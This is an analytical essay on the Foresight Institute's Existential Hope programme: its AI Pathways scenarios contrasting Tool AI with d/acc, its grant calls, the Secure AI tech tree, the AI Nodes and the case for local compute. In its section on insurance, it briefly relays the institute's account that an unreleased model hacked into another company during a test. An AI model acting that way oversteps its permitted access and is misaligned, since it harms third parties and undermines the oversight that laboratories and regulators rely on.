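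A second $10,000 prize, for a single meme, caused more argument. In *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize*, elte (2025) complained that the best-known images of the future are dystopian, such as *1984* and *Black Mirror*, and asked for equally catchy hopeful ones. Ben Stevenson replied that perhaps $100 was enough and the rest could save children or animals. Another reader, Larks, answered that popularising an idea has sometimes brought very high returns, and that a prize has to be divided by the number of entrants to find its value to each. With 100 serious entrants, a $10,000 prize is worth $100 to each on average, and a $100 prize is worth $1.

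Nick Laing doubted that any contest had more than a 5 per cent chance of producing something as strong as *1984*. If the chance were 5 per cent, the prize would pay for itself if such a meme were worth at least $200,000, which seems easy to believe. At one chance in a thousand, the meme would have to be worth $10 million. Larks made the stronger argument about incentives, but a large prize can't make a phrase catch on, and a 5 per cent chance seems too high.

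By 2026 Existential Hope had its own newsletter, separate from the institute's main one. It was advertised as coming out roughly every two months, but twelve issues went out between mid-April and mid-June. Some issues are essays on subjects such as ageing, fertility and chronic disease, and others present new podcast episodes. In one from June, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis blames people for training AI to act like a villain from science fiction. If he is right, hopeful stories could improve how AI behaves as well as cheer up their readers, because models are trained on them.

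In an early 2026 episode of the Foresight Institute's *The Existential Hope Podcast*, Marc Canal of the McKinsey Global Institute describes a world in which the poorest country in 2100 is as rich as Switzerland is today. He thinks growth like that of the past twenty years would be enough, and that the main obstacle is people's lack of belief in progress, more than any shortage of resources. But the poorer a country is now, the faster it would have to grow. A country with a quarter of Switzerland's income per person would need to grow by 1.9 per cent a year for 74 years, while one with a fortieth would need 5.1 per cent. South Korea and Taiwan have grown at about that rate since the 1950s, but very few other countries have, and a lack of belief doesn't seem enough to explain that.

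In the other, more cautious episode, Constance Li, founder of Sentient Futures, discusses how cameras and sensors on farms could detect suffering as well as lost productivity. She also thinks AI could make farm animals' lives worse, depending on what people decide. This is closer to what Cotton-Barratt and Ord meant, since she describes a large possible gain and says what it depends on.

### Two futures for 2035

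The programme's most detailed work on AI is *AI Pathways*, by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, which the Foresight Institute published in August 2025. It consists of two scenarios that run to 2035. Petrini and Erkers thought most writing about AI's future assumed either a fast race to AGI or central control, and they wanted to work out two alternatives that people often mentioned but rarely described.

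They interviewed experts, drafted the scenarios, and revised them over several rounds of comments. Thirteen people contributed to each scenario, and no one contributed to more than one. The institute told readers on LessWrong that the scenarios were "not predictions or endorsements", and that each was plausible only under certain conditions.

In the first scenario, developers build Tool AI, powerful systems that people can control, with little autonomy and often a narrow purpose. These tools speed up research and other work but leave decisions to people. Aguirre, one of the contributors, had already made the case for Tool AI in *Keep The Future Human*, arguing that tools can provide almost everything people want from AGI. He proposes to "close the Gates" to AGI and superintelligence, at least for a while, and to build many other kinds of AI. In *Tools or Agents?* (2025), a Foresight Institute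 podcast episode about the scenario, he discusses how incentives, legal liability and design choices could bring it about.

To share the money, Petrini and Erkers also imagine national and regional funds that own part of the AI infrastructure, robots and automated factories, and pay every citizen a dividend. Hall similarly concluded in 2009 that everyone would need some capital. Paying $10,000 a year to 300 million people would cost $3 trillion, not far below the total annual profits of American companies today. The funds would therefore have to own a very large share of the economy, or the economy would have to grow a lot first. Poverty remains a problem in the scenario.

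Tool AI's main weakness is that an agent is often more useful to its owner than a tool. A company that must approve every step will lose time to a rival that doesn't, so somebody has to stop the rival. Since the scenario came out, developers have moved further towards agents. Aguirre was still arguing for tools in May 2026, in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools Not AI Replacements*. By then his requirements included liability, limits on access, outside guardrails and international cooperation. These are demanding conditions, and Foresight's 2019 workshop had struggled with international cooperation.

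The second scenario is about d/acc, short for decentralized, democratic, defensive acceleration. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed the idea and restated it in *d/acc* (2025). He wants technology to advance quickly, with most of the effort going into inventions that help defenders more than attackers. In the scenario, many local groups build such systems without waiting for a central plan. The scenario is much like the multipolar future in *Gaming the Future*, but its examples include food, power and scientific careers as well as software.

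Electricity is an example of how it is supposed to work. A town installs solar panels and batteries, and software buys power when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. The system stays connected to the national grid to earn this income, but it can disconnect at once if the grid fails. Such systems spread more because of falling costs and new sources of income than because people want to live off the grid. Petrini and Erkers also say the result could be unfair, since rich towns could afford several days of backup power and poor ones could not.

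In a comment on the Foresight Institute's launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader who went through the proposals in detail liked the idea of using electric vehicles as backup power but thought batteries were far too expensive for days of storage. The business model makes this worse, because a battery pays for itself through hundreds of evening sales a year, and one kept full for a three-day blackout earns almost nothing. If the town relies on the same charge for both income and backup, the battery may be empty when the grid fails.

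The reader also objected to growing food in containers under lamps. Solar panels turn about a fifth of sunlight into electricity, and lamps turn perhaps half of that back into light, so each square metre of lettuce needs several square metres of panels. Petrini and Erkers meant local farms to supplement ordinary agriculture, which weakens the objection. But the "baseline of food security" they hope for would require staple crops, which need much more light than lettuce.

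The two futures are hard to combine because tool AI depends on somebody preventing people from building dangerous agents, while d/acc spreads the means of building things as widely as possible. Erkers discussed ways of combining them, and the trade-off between safety and speed, in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025). It seems possible to combine them by strictly limiting the few most powerful systems and allowing free development of everything else, but this only works while those systems need equipment that few people can get.

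### Who preferred tools, and for how long

Petrini and Erkers reported that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. The same reader was surprised, because in the reader's own surveys a ban on AI agents had little support on LessWrong and got one vote out of 39 on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader added that the question implied a permanent ban and that a temporary one might have done better. elte, who had posted the announcement, agreed that people saw Tool AI as a mostly interim solution that would let society adjust and prepare, and leave open the choice of building AGI later.

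This reply explains much of the gap. People can also prefer a future without agents and still oppose a ban, because they think it would fail or would give governments too much power. But the claim about experts is weak evidence in any case, because the interviewees were chosen to help develop two ideas, not to represent experts in general. Aguirre, one of the interviewees, had already argued for Tool AI in print, and two of the people who commented on d/acc, Duettmann and Peterson, came from the institute. The interim version also doesn't explain how it would end. Somebody must decide when society is ready for AGI, and the developers who are furthest ahead will want to decide early.

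A wider worry is that choosing futures because they are attractive makes them look more likely than they are. Detail adds to the effect, because each added development makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a scenario depends on ten separate developments, each with an 80 per cent chance, all ten happen together only about 11 per cent of the time. Other scenario writers guard against this by including futures that nobody wants. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios that range from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science, started from the most important uncertainties so that officials could test a policy against different outcomes.

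Petrini and Erkers had a fair reason for not describing disasters. Plenty of people were already doing that, and a planner who sees only disasters knows what to avoid but not what to aim for. The two scenarios work well as goals but less well for "stress-testing", which the institute also recommends, because a policy that succeeds in two fairly good futures may still fail in a bad one. Stress-testing would need a third scenario in which developers ignore both paths.

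Forecasts could correct some of the bias. The institute and Metaculus, a site where people publish probabilities for future events, wrote questions about milestones in each scenario and offered $5,000 to the eight people who left the best comments. That contest ended in November 2025, but the questions stay open until 2030. The prize rewarded reasoning rather than accuracy, which made sense because nobody can score a forecast about 2030 yet. Even accurate forecasts will only show whether the milestones arrive, and they could arrive without the rest of the scenario. For example, towns could install all the batteries in the d/acc scenario while a single company built AGI.

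### How many people read it

The Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* had over 17,000 subscribers in May 2026, the latest figure available. That is a respectable number for a nonprofit's newsletter, but its issues get few likes. The twelve issues published from 13 April to 18 June 2026 had 116 likes in total, including 38 for one essay, "Beyond optimization". The median was 6.5, or about one like for every 2,600 subscribers. Essays in the series "Existential Hope in Practice" averaged 9.5 likes and podcast announcements 3.8, perhaps because the essays have outside co-authors who bring their own readers. Most posts in the institute's main newsletter also got only a few likes in 2025.

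Likes undercount readers, because many people read a newsletter in their email without liking it, and the newest issues had had less time to collect likes. Subscriber numbers are too high, because they include people who no longer open the emails. The share of subscribers who open each issue would resolve much of this uncertainty, but the institute hasn't published it. A typical issue could have a few hundred readers or several thousand.

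Forum activity shows a similar pattern. The announcement of *AI Pathways* scored 44 on the Effective Altruism Forum and had four comments, two of them from the reader who examined both scenarios. The Meme Prize scored only 22 but started a much longer discussion, mostly about the money. These scores also don't equal the number of voters, because experienced members' votes count for more. The worldbuilding course's online gallery has about 70 to 80 entries, including one labeled as a test of the submission form.

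The clearest outside interest has come from the Future of Life Institute, which has more than 70,000 newsletter subscribers and interviewed Erkers about *AI Pathways* in September 2025. But the institute is hardly independent, because it helped create the course, and its chief executive, Aguirre, and his colleague Emilia Javorsky contributed to the scenarios. Aguirre's later work on Tool AI continues an argument he was already making, so it can't be credited to the programme.

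The programme has had more success in attracting speakers. The Foresight Institute lists podcast interviews with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, on why the safest AI might be uncertain about what people want, and with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, on how citizens dealt with AI deepfakes. It also supports about seven Existential Hope fellows a year, who have included Fin Moorhouse, who works with MacAskill on *Better Futures*. A small audience that includes people like these may matter more than a large one, but likes and subscriber counts can't measure that.

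## Grant calls, the tech tree and the AI Nodes (2023 to 2026)

The institute's grant programmes pay people to work towards the good futures that the Existential Hope programme describes. In each call for applications, the staff explain which problems they think other funders neglect, so the calls record how the institute's priorities have changed.

The first AI safety grants, in 2023, offered $1 million to $1.2 million a year for cryptography and computer security, for safety in a world of many AI systems, and for whole brain emulation (running a copy of a brain as software). A copied mind might share human values from the start, so the institute hoped emulations would make AGI less dangerous if they arrived before it. It also invited cheaper "lo-fi" versions, such as a model of a mouse trained on video of the animal's whole life, with no data from its brain.

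By 2025 the budget had grown to about $5 million a year. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025) added the automation of research and forecasting. It excluded general alignment research, which many other funders already supported, and AI for medicine. A few months later the Foresight Institute stopped taking general applications and asked for specific work in 39 areas. The list it posted on LessWrong includes AI agents that read papers and design experiments, and others that find and enforce deals that benefit everyone.

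In November 2025 the Foresight Institute tied its grants to two new offices, which it calls AI Nodes, and began to favour projects that rely mainly on AI to make progress. Under the mid-2026 terms in its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, it gave about $3 million a year. That total also covered longevity and nanotechnology, which previously had their own small grants, so the money for AI safety had fallen by more than 40 per cent. In a later edition, the call that closed on 31 October 2026 put local compute first, meaning AI hardware that its users own and control.

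| Call | Money per year | Size of grants | Areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1–1.2 million | not given | Security and cryptography; many-agent safety; brain emulation |
| 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million | $10,000 to over $300,000 in the past | The same, plus automated research and forecasting, and wider neurotechnology |
| Mid-2026 | about $3 million | $10,000–100,000 | Seven areas, including private AI, longevity and nanotechnology |
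| October 2026 | not given | typically $30,000–100,000 | Local compute; coordination and accountability; AI-first science |

Foresight was right that alignment had other backers. The British government's AI Security Institute says its Alignment Project has since raised £27 million. Foresight's claim about safety among many AI systems has held up less well. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offers up to $1 million for a single project, ten times the top of Foresight's usual range.

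Reviewers for the October call look for projects that reduce existential risk from AI and can show concrete results within one to three years, because the institute expects AGI soon. They favour risky ideas with a large possible benefit, and small teams that spend money on computing instead of salaries. Grantees must publish their code, data and other outputs as open source. Decisions take about three months, so the institute should choose the winners around the end of January 2027.

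### Cooperation and insurance

In *II. Coordination and accountability*, the Foresight Institute asks for ways to keep AI systems in check without giving one company or government all the power. One starting point is Andrew Critch's work on boundaries. AI agents with different values don't have to agree on what is good if they agree on which boundaries to respect, such as a person's body or a company's private data. Such boundaries may not prevent harms that spread across them, as smoke drifts over a fence between neighbours.

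The institute concedes that tools for cooperation can also help agents collude. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* gives price-fixing, crime rings and coups as examples. Its particular warning about confidential tools is awkward for a programme that has promoted privacy technology for years.

The call also asks for work on AI insurance. The institute describes the summer of 2026 as a "wake-up call". By its account, an unreleased model hacked into another company during a test, no rule required anyone to report it, and government intervention cut off researchers' access to some models overnight. Insurers could judge risk independently of both laboratories and governments, and charge careless laboratories more.

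But nobody can pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a laboratory has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. A fair premium would be $1 billion a year, which would give the laboratory a strong reason to be careful. If the insurer can pay only $10 billion, the fair premium drops to $10 million and most of the incentive disappears. One remedy in the call is to make laboratories liable for near misses. If there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, charging $10 billion for each near miss brings the expected cost back to $1 billion a year. Someone has to find out about the near misses, however, so this plan needs the reporting rules that were missing in the summer.

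### What the grants have produced

In March 2025 the Foresight Institute announced a grant to Paul Schneider to test whether AI systems forecast better after discussing their forecasts. A paper with the same title as his project, *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), followed in December. In the paper, three AI forecasters each give a probability and their reasons, read what the other two wrote, and decide whether to change their answers. They are told that they don't have to, which is sensible because if they simply moved towards each other's answers, discussion would add nothing beyond averaging. Discussion helps if the forecasters have identified different considerations, which is less likely when they were trained on much the same text.

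One of the smallest awards had the most tangible result. Olga Botvinnik, JJ Hales and Karl Pfleger won $10,000 in a pitch contest at a Foresight Institute event and used it to hold a hackathon. In June 2025 the institute reported that participants had prepared 36 ageing datasets, totalling 66.6 gigabytes, for machine learning and put them online. The prize works out to about $280 per dataset.

Other grants paid for surveys, which help people choose problems rather than solve them. Christian Schroeder de Witt, at Oxford, published a review that classifies the threats to security among AI agents and describes the open problems. Five researchers wrote a report on how close science is to emulating a human brain.

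The effect of the grants is hard to judge. According to the Institute for Progress, it and other funders have since backed Herbie Bradley, a former grantee, to explore founding a nonprofit that would remove a common type of security flaw from open-source software, but he might have won that funding anyway. Past grantees also include well-established researchers, such as the neuroscientist Ed Boyden, and Mark Miller, who helped write the theory behind the programme. The 2025 terms required grantees to report twice a year on progress against agreed milestones. Those reports would be a better guide to the grants' effect than the newsletters, which mostly describe what grantees plan to do.

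### The Secure AI tech tree

In June 2025 the institute also launched the Secure AI tech tree, a map of the field. The name comes from strategy games in which players must discover one technology before reaching the next. Linda Petrini, who co-wrote *AI Pathways*, was its lead curator. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI* presents the tree as a guide for researchers, funders and policymakers. The tree shows technical paths towards secure AI, the unsolved problems on each, possible solutions and the people working on them. A chatbot suggests relevant papers and laboratories.

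The 2024 workshop's plan for testing private models illustrates how such a map works. The goal is for outsiders to check a company's model for dangerous abilities. The capability they need is a test that keeps both sides' information secret, which secure multi-party computation can provide. The obstacle is that this method takes an enormous amount of computation on large models. A possible solution is a chip with a sealed compartment that runs the test at close to normal speed and releases only the result. Both sides must then trust the chip's maker, so the next problem is how to check a chip for hidden trapdoors.

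A funder who sees several paths stop at the same obstacle has good reason to pay for work on it. But the paths depend on the curators' judgement about what leads where, and a missing path is easy to overlook because the map looks complete without it. Curators also have to keep revising the map because the field changes every month.

### Hubs in San Francisco, Berlin and Cape Town

The Nodes in San Francisco and Berlin were due to open on 1 April 2026, according to a copy of the institute's plans kept by the Longterm Wiki. Each offers grants, free office space and computing power, and researchers can apply for any of these separately. The institute added what it calls an xNode in Cape Town with the Cape Institute for Safe AI. Foresight also offers other groups advice on hardware and a little seed money to start their own, and hopes the Nodes will eventually share computing power while governing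 themselves.

In *Today is a big day for Foresight*, the Berlin manager, Bradley Royes, argues that people learn far more from sharing a room than from a video call. He also compares Berlin's network of AI groups to the communications network that the engineer Paul Baran designed in the 1960s, in which every point connects to several others so that no single failure can break the whole. The Nodes are still far from that design, because one institute pays for the two main hubs, chooses the grantees, and strongly prefers applicants who will work in person at one of them. This may well produce better research, but it is an odd way to decentralize AI, since a researcher who can't get to San Francisco or Berlin has a much smaller chance of a grant.

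In July 2026 the Berlin Node hosted the Foresight Institute's *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop*, a two-day meeting for about 80 people. Participants discussed AI systems that find and repair security holes, ways to use AI without exposing private data, and cooperation among AI agents. They also voted on a $10,000 prize for the best project. Pascal Berrang spoke on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. A company could use one to show that its model has a safety property while keeping the model secret. Evan Harris spoke on how AI could undermine the trust that open-source projects depend on, a concern for the institute because it requires open source.

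The main public result of the Nodes so far is eight recorded talks. The institute gives projects up to three years to reach their milestones, so it is too early to expect many finished projects.

### The case for local compute

Duettmann titled her own talk at the workshop "Sovereign Compute Starts at Home", and an article on the Nodes' mission is titled "Open Science Needs Open Compute". The Foresight Institute's *I. Local Compute* gives the argument in more detail. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are now good enough for serious research, but most researchers still rent the computers to run them. Renting can expose private data, prices are rising, and the owner or a government may give the machines to someone else. The institute also thinks that people will soon need AI to think and work, so those who own no compute will have little say in the future. It wants to fund a small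 cluster that an average person could run at home, with a business plan for selling it widely.

As evidence of concentration, the call states that five companies hold 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. The figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned that share at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI used the chips' top speeds to convert them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. It worked out who owned them mainly from analysts' estimates, company statements and financial filings, according to its *Methodology*. Its newsletter put the share at "about two-thirds". The 71 per cent is therefore approximate, and it was ten months old when the call closed.

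The number also measures ownership, not use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* makes clear. The five companies rent out much of their capacity, and most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers. But the owners still decide who may rent and at what price. Even OpenAI and Anthropic depend on them for almost all their compute, so the institute's worry about access is reasonable.

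Owning a computer solves only some of the problems in the call. In *Open ‘AI’ models are the future*, Will Styler points out that a scientist who uses a company's model over the internet can't confirm that it hasn't changed since yesterday. That is a good reason to use open models, but they work just as well on rented machines. The researchers who lost access overnight in 2026 were using closed models, which they couldn't have run on their own computers.

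Privacy is a better reason, if the owner can keep the machine secure. According to guidance from ESIIL, an environmental data laboratory in Colorado, a group that runs its own models has the most control over sensitive data but must also handle security, backups, upgrades and everything else. Ryan Daniels (2026) described similar difficulties in a talk at Cambridge on turning raw hardware into a reliable AI service. If a university team finds this hard, an average household will find it harder, and a neglected home server could leak more than a well-run data centre. The institute is therefore right to ask for software that people can run without an expert.

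Whether owning a machine saves money depends mostly on how much people use it. Suppose it costs $10,000, uses 20 cents of electricity an hour and replaces a rented one at $2 an hour. The owner saves $1.80 an hour and recovers the cost after about 5,600 hours. A laboratory that runs it day and night would recover the cost in under eight months. Someone who uses it for an hour a day would need 15 years, by which time the machine will be obsolete. Even if the rental price doubled, that person would need about seven years.

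The day before the call closed, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks running models at home makes no sense. Altman sells the alternative, but on cost alone he is right about most households. The institute suggests that owners could sell their machines' idle hours. This would help with the cost, but a machine bought for privacy would then handle strangers' requests.

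No such cluster can train a leading model. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026), who shares the institute's fear of concentration, puts the full cost of a new one in the billions of dollars. At $3 million a year, the institute's grants would take more than 300 years to add up to $1 billion. Owners of local clusters therefore rely on large developers to keep publishing open models, and the best of these trail the best closed models by some months. That gap matters little to someone analysing brain scans, but a safety researcher may need to study the newest systems before anyone can misuse them.

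Owners also rely on a few chipmakers. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* describes how countries still depend on American technology after they build their own data centres. The same applies to someone with a cluster in a spare room. Public supercomputers are another option. The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* describes how a team with no data centre in late 2023 had one of the world's most powerful AI machines, running on open-source software, less than two years later. Such a machine gives researchers far more computing power than a $100,000 grant could buy, but a public body decides who can use it.

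Local compute looks most worthwhile for laboratories with sensitive data and steady workloads. For ordinary people, the argument for it depends on whether they value independence enough to pay extra.

### Wide access and misuse

The institute admits that open source and open compute "can be dangerous in some ways". Its newsletter gave an example in 2025, reporting that leading models had beaten expert virologists at solving practical laboratory problems. A company that hosts such a model can watch for suspicious requests and cut off a user, but nobody can do that for an open model on a private machine, or recall the model once people have copied it.

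Most of this danger comes from open models, since an attacker who has one can already rent a computer to run it. Private hardware adds to the danger because there is no rental company that might notice the misuse. It would also complicate Aguirre's plan to control AI through its chips, although a few chips in a house matter much less to that plan than a data centre does.

The institute replies that centralization "also comes with its own risks" and that the question needs nuance. This is true, and a government or company with sole control of powerful AI could do enormous harm. But the reply doesn't help decide which tools are too dangerous to publish, and the institute's own rules have become less nuanced. In mid-2026 it preferred open source "unless there are specific reasons preventing it". The October terms require open source and list no exceptions. A grantee who built a program for finding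 security holes would have to publish it, making it available to attackers as well as defenders. Allowing a delay, so that defenders could repair the holes first, would fix much of this problem with little loss of openness.

### Faster science

The Foresight Institute's *III. AI-first science* returns to the institute's oldest interests. It notes that Drexler's book paired nanotechnology, the engine of creation, with AI, the engine of design, and argues that AI has now arrived and can help build nanotechnology. On longevity, it argues that ageing may be fairly easy to solve once highly capable AI exists, so the urgent task is to keep people alive until then. This includes research on replacing old tissue and on biostasis, preserving an organ or a whole body so that doctors can revive it later.

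These aims fit poorly with the selection criteria. The institute has promoted molecular nanotechnology for forty years, but applicants must now show results within three years. That could be long enough to improve simulation software, but not to build a working nanofactory. The mid-2026 terms exempted nanotechnology and longevity from the AI safety criteria, but the October call lists reducing existential risk from AI as a criterion for every area. It is hard to see how better methods for freezing kidneys would meet it.

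Royes believes that safety and science share methods, so progress in one often helps the other. That progress can also help people who are making AI more dangerous. An open-source agent that designs biology experiments may need only small changes to design AI experiments, and its developers can't choose who makes those changes. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, was more cautious in a grant call for tools that improve how models handle knowledge. It set the limits to avoid rewarding work on agents or on abilities that could help a model deceive people.

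Brain emulation has the same problem, but worse. The institute describes it as a safer alternative to misaligned AI because a human-like mind might be easier to understand and align. But researchers would learn much about how intelligence works long before they could emulate a complete human brain, and AI developers could use those discoveries immediately. The plan makes people safer only if emulation arrives before AGI, and the institute assumes in its criteria that AGI is close.
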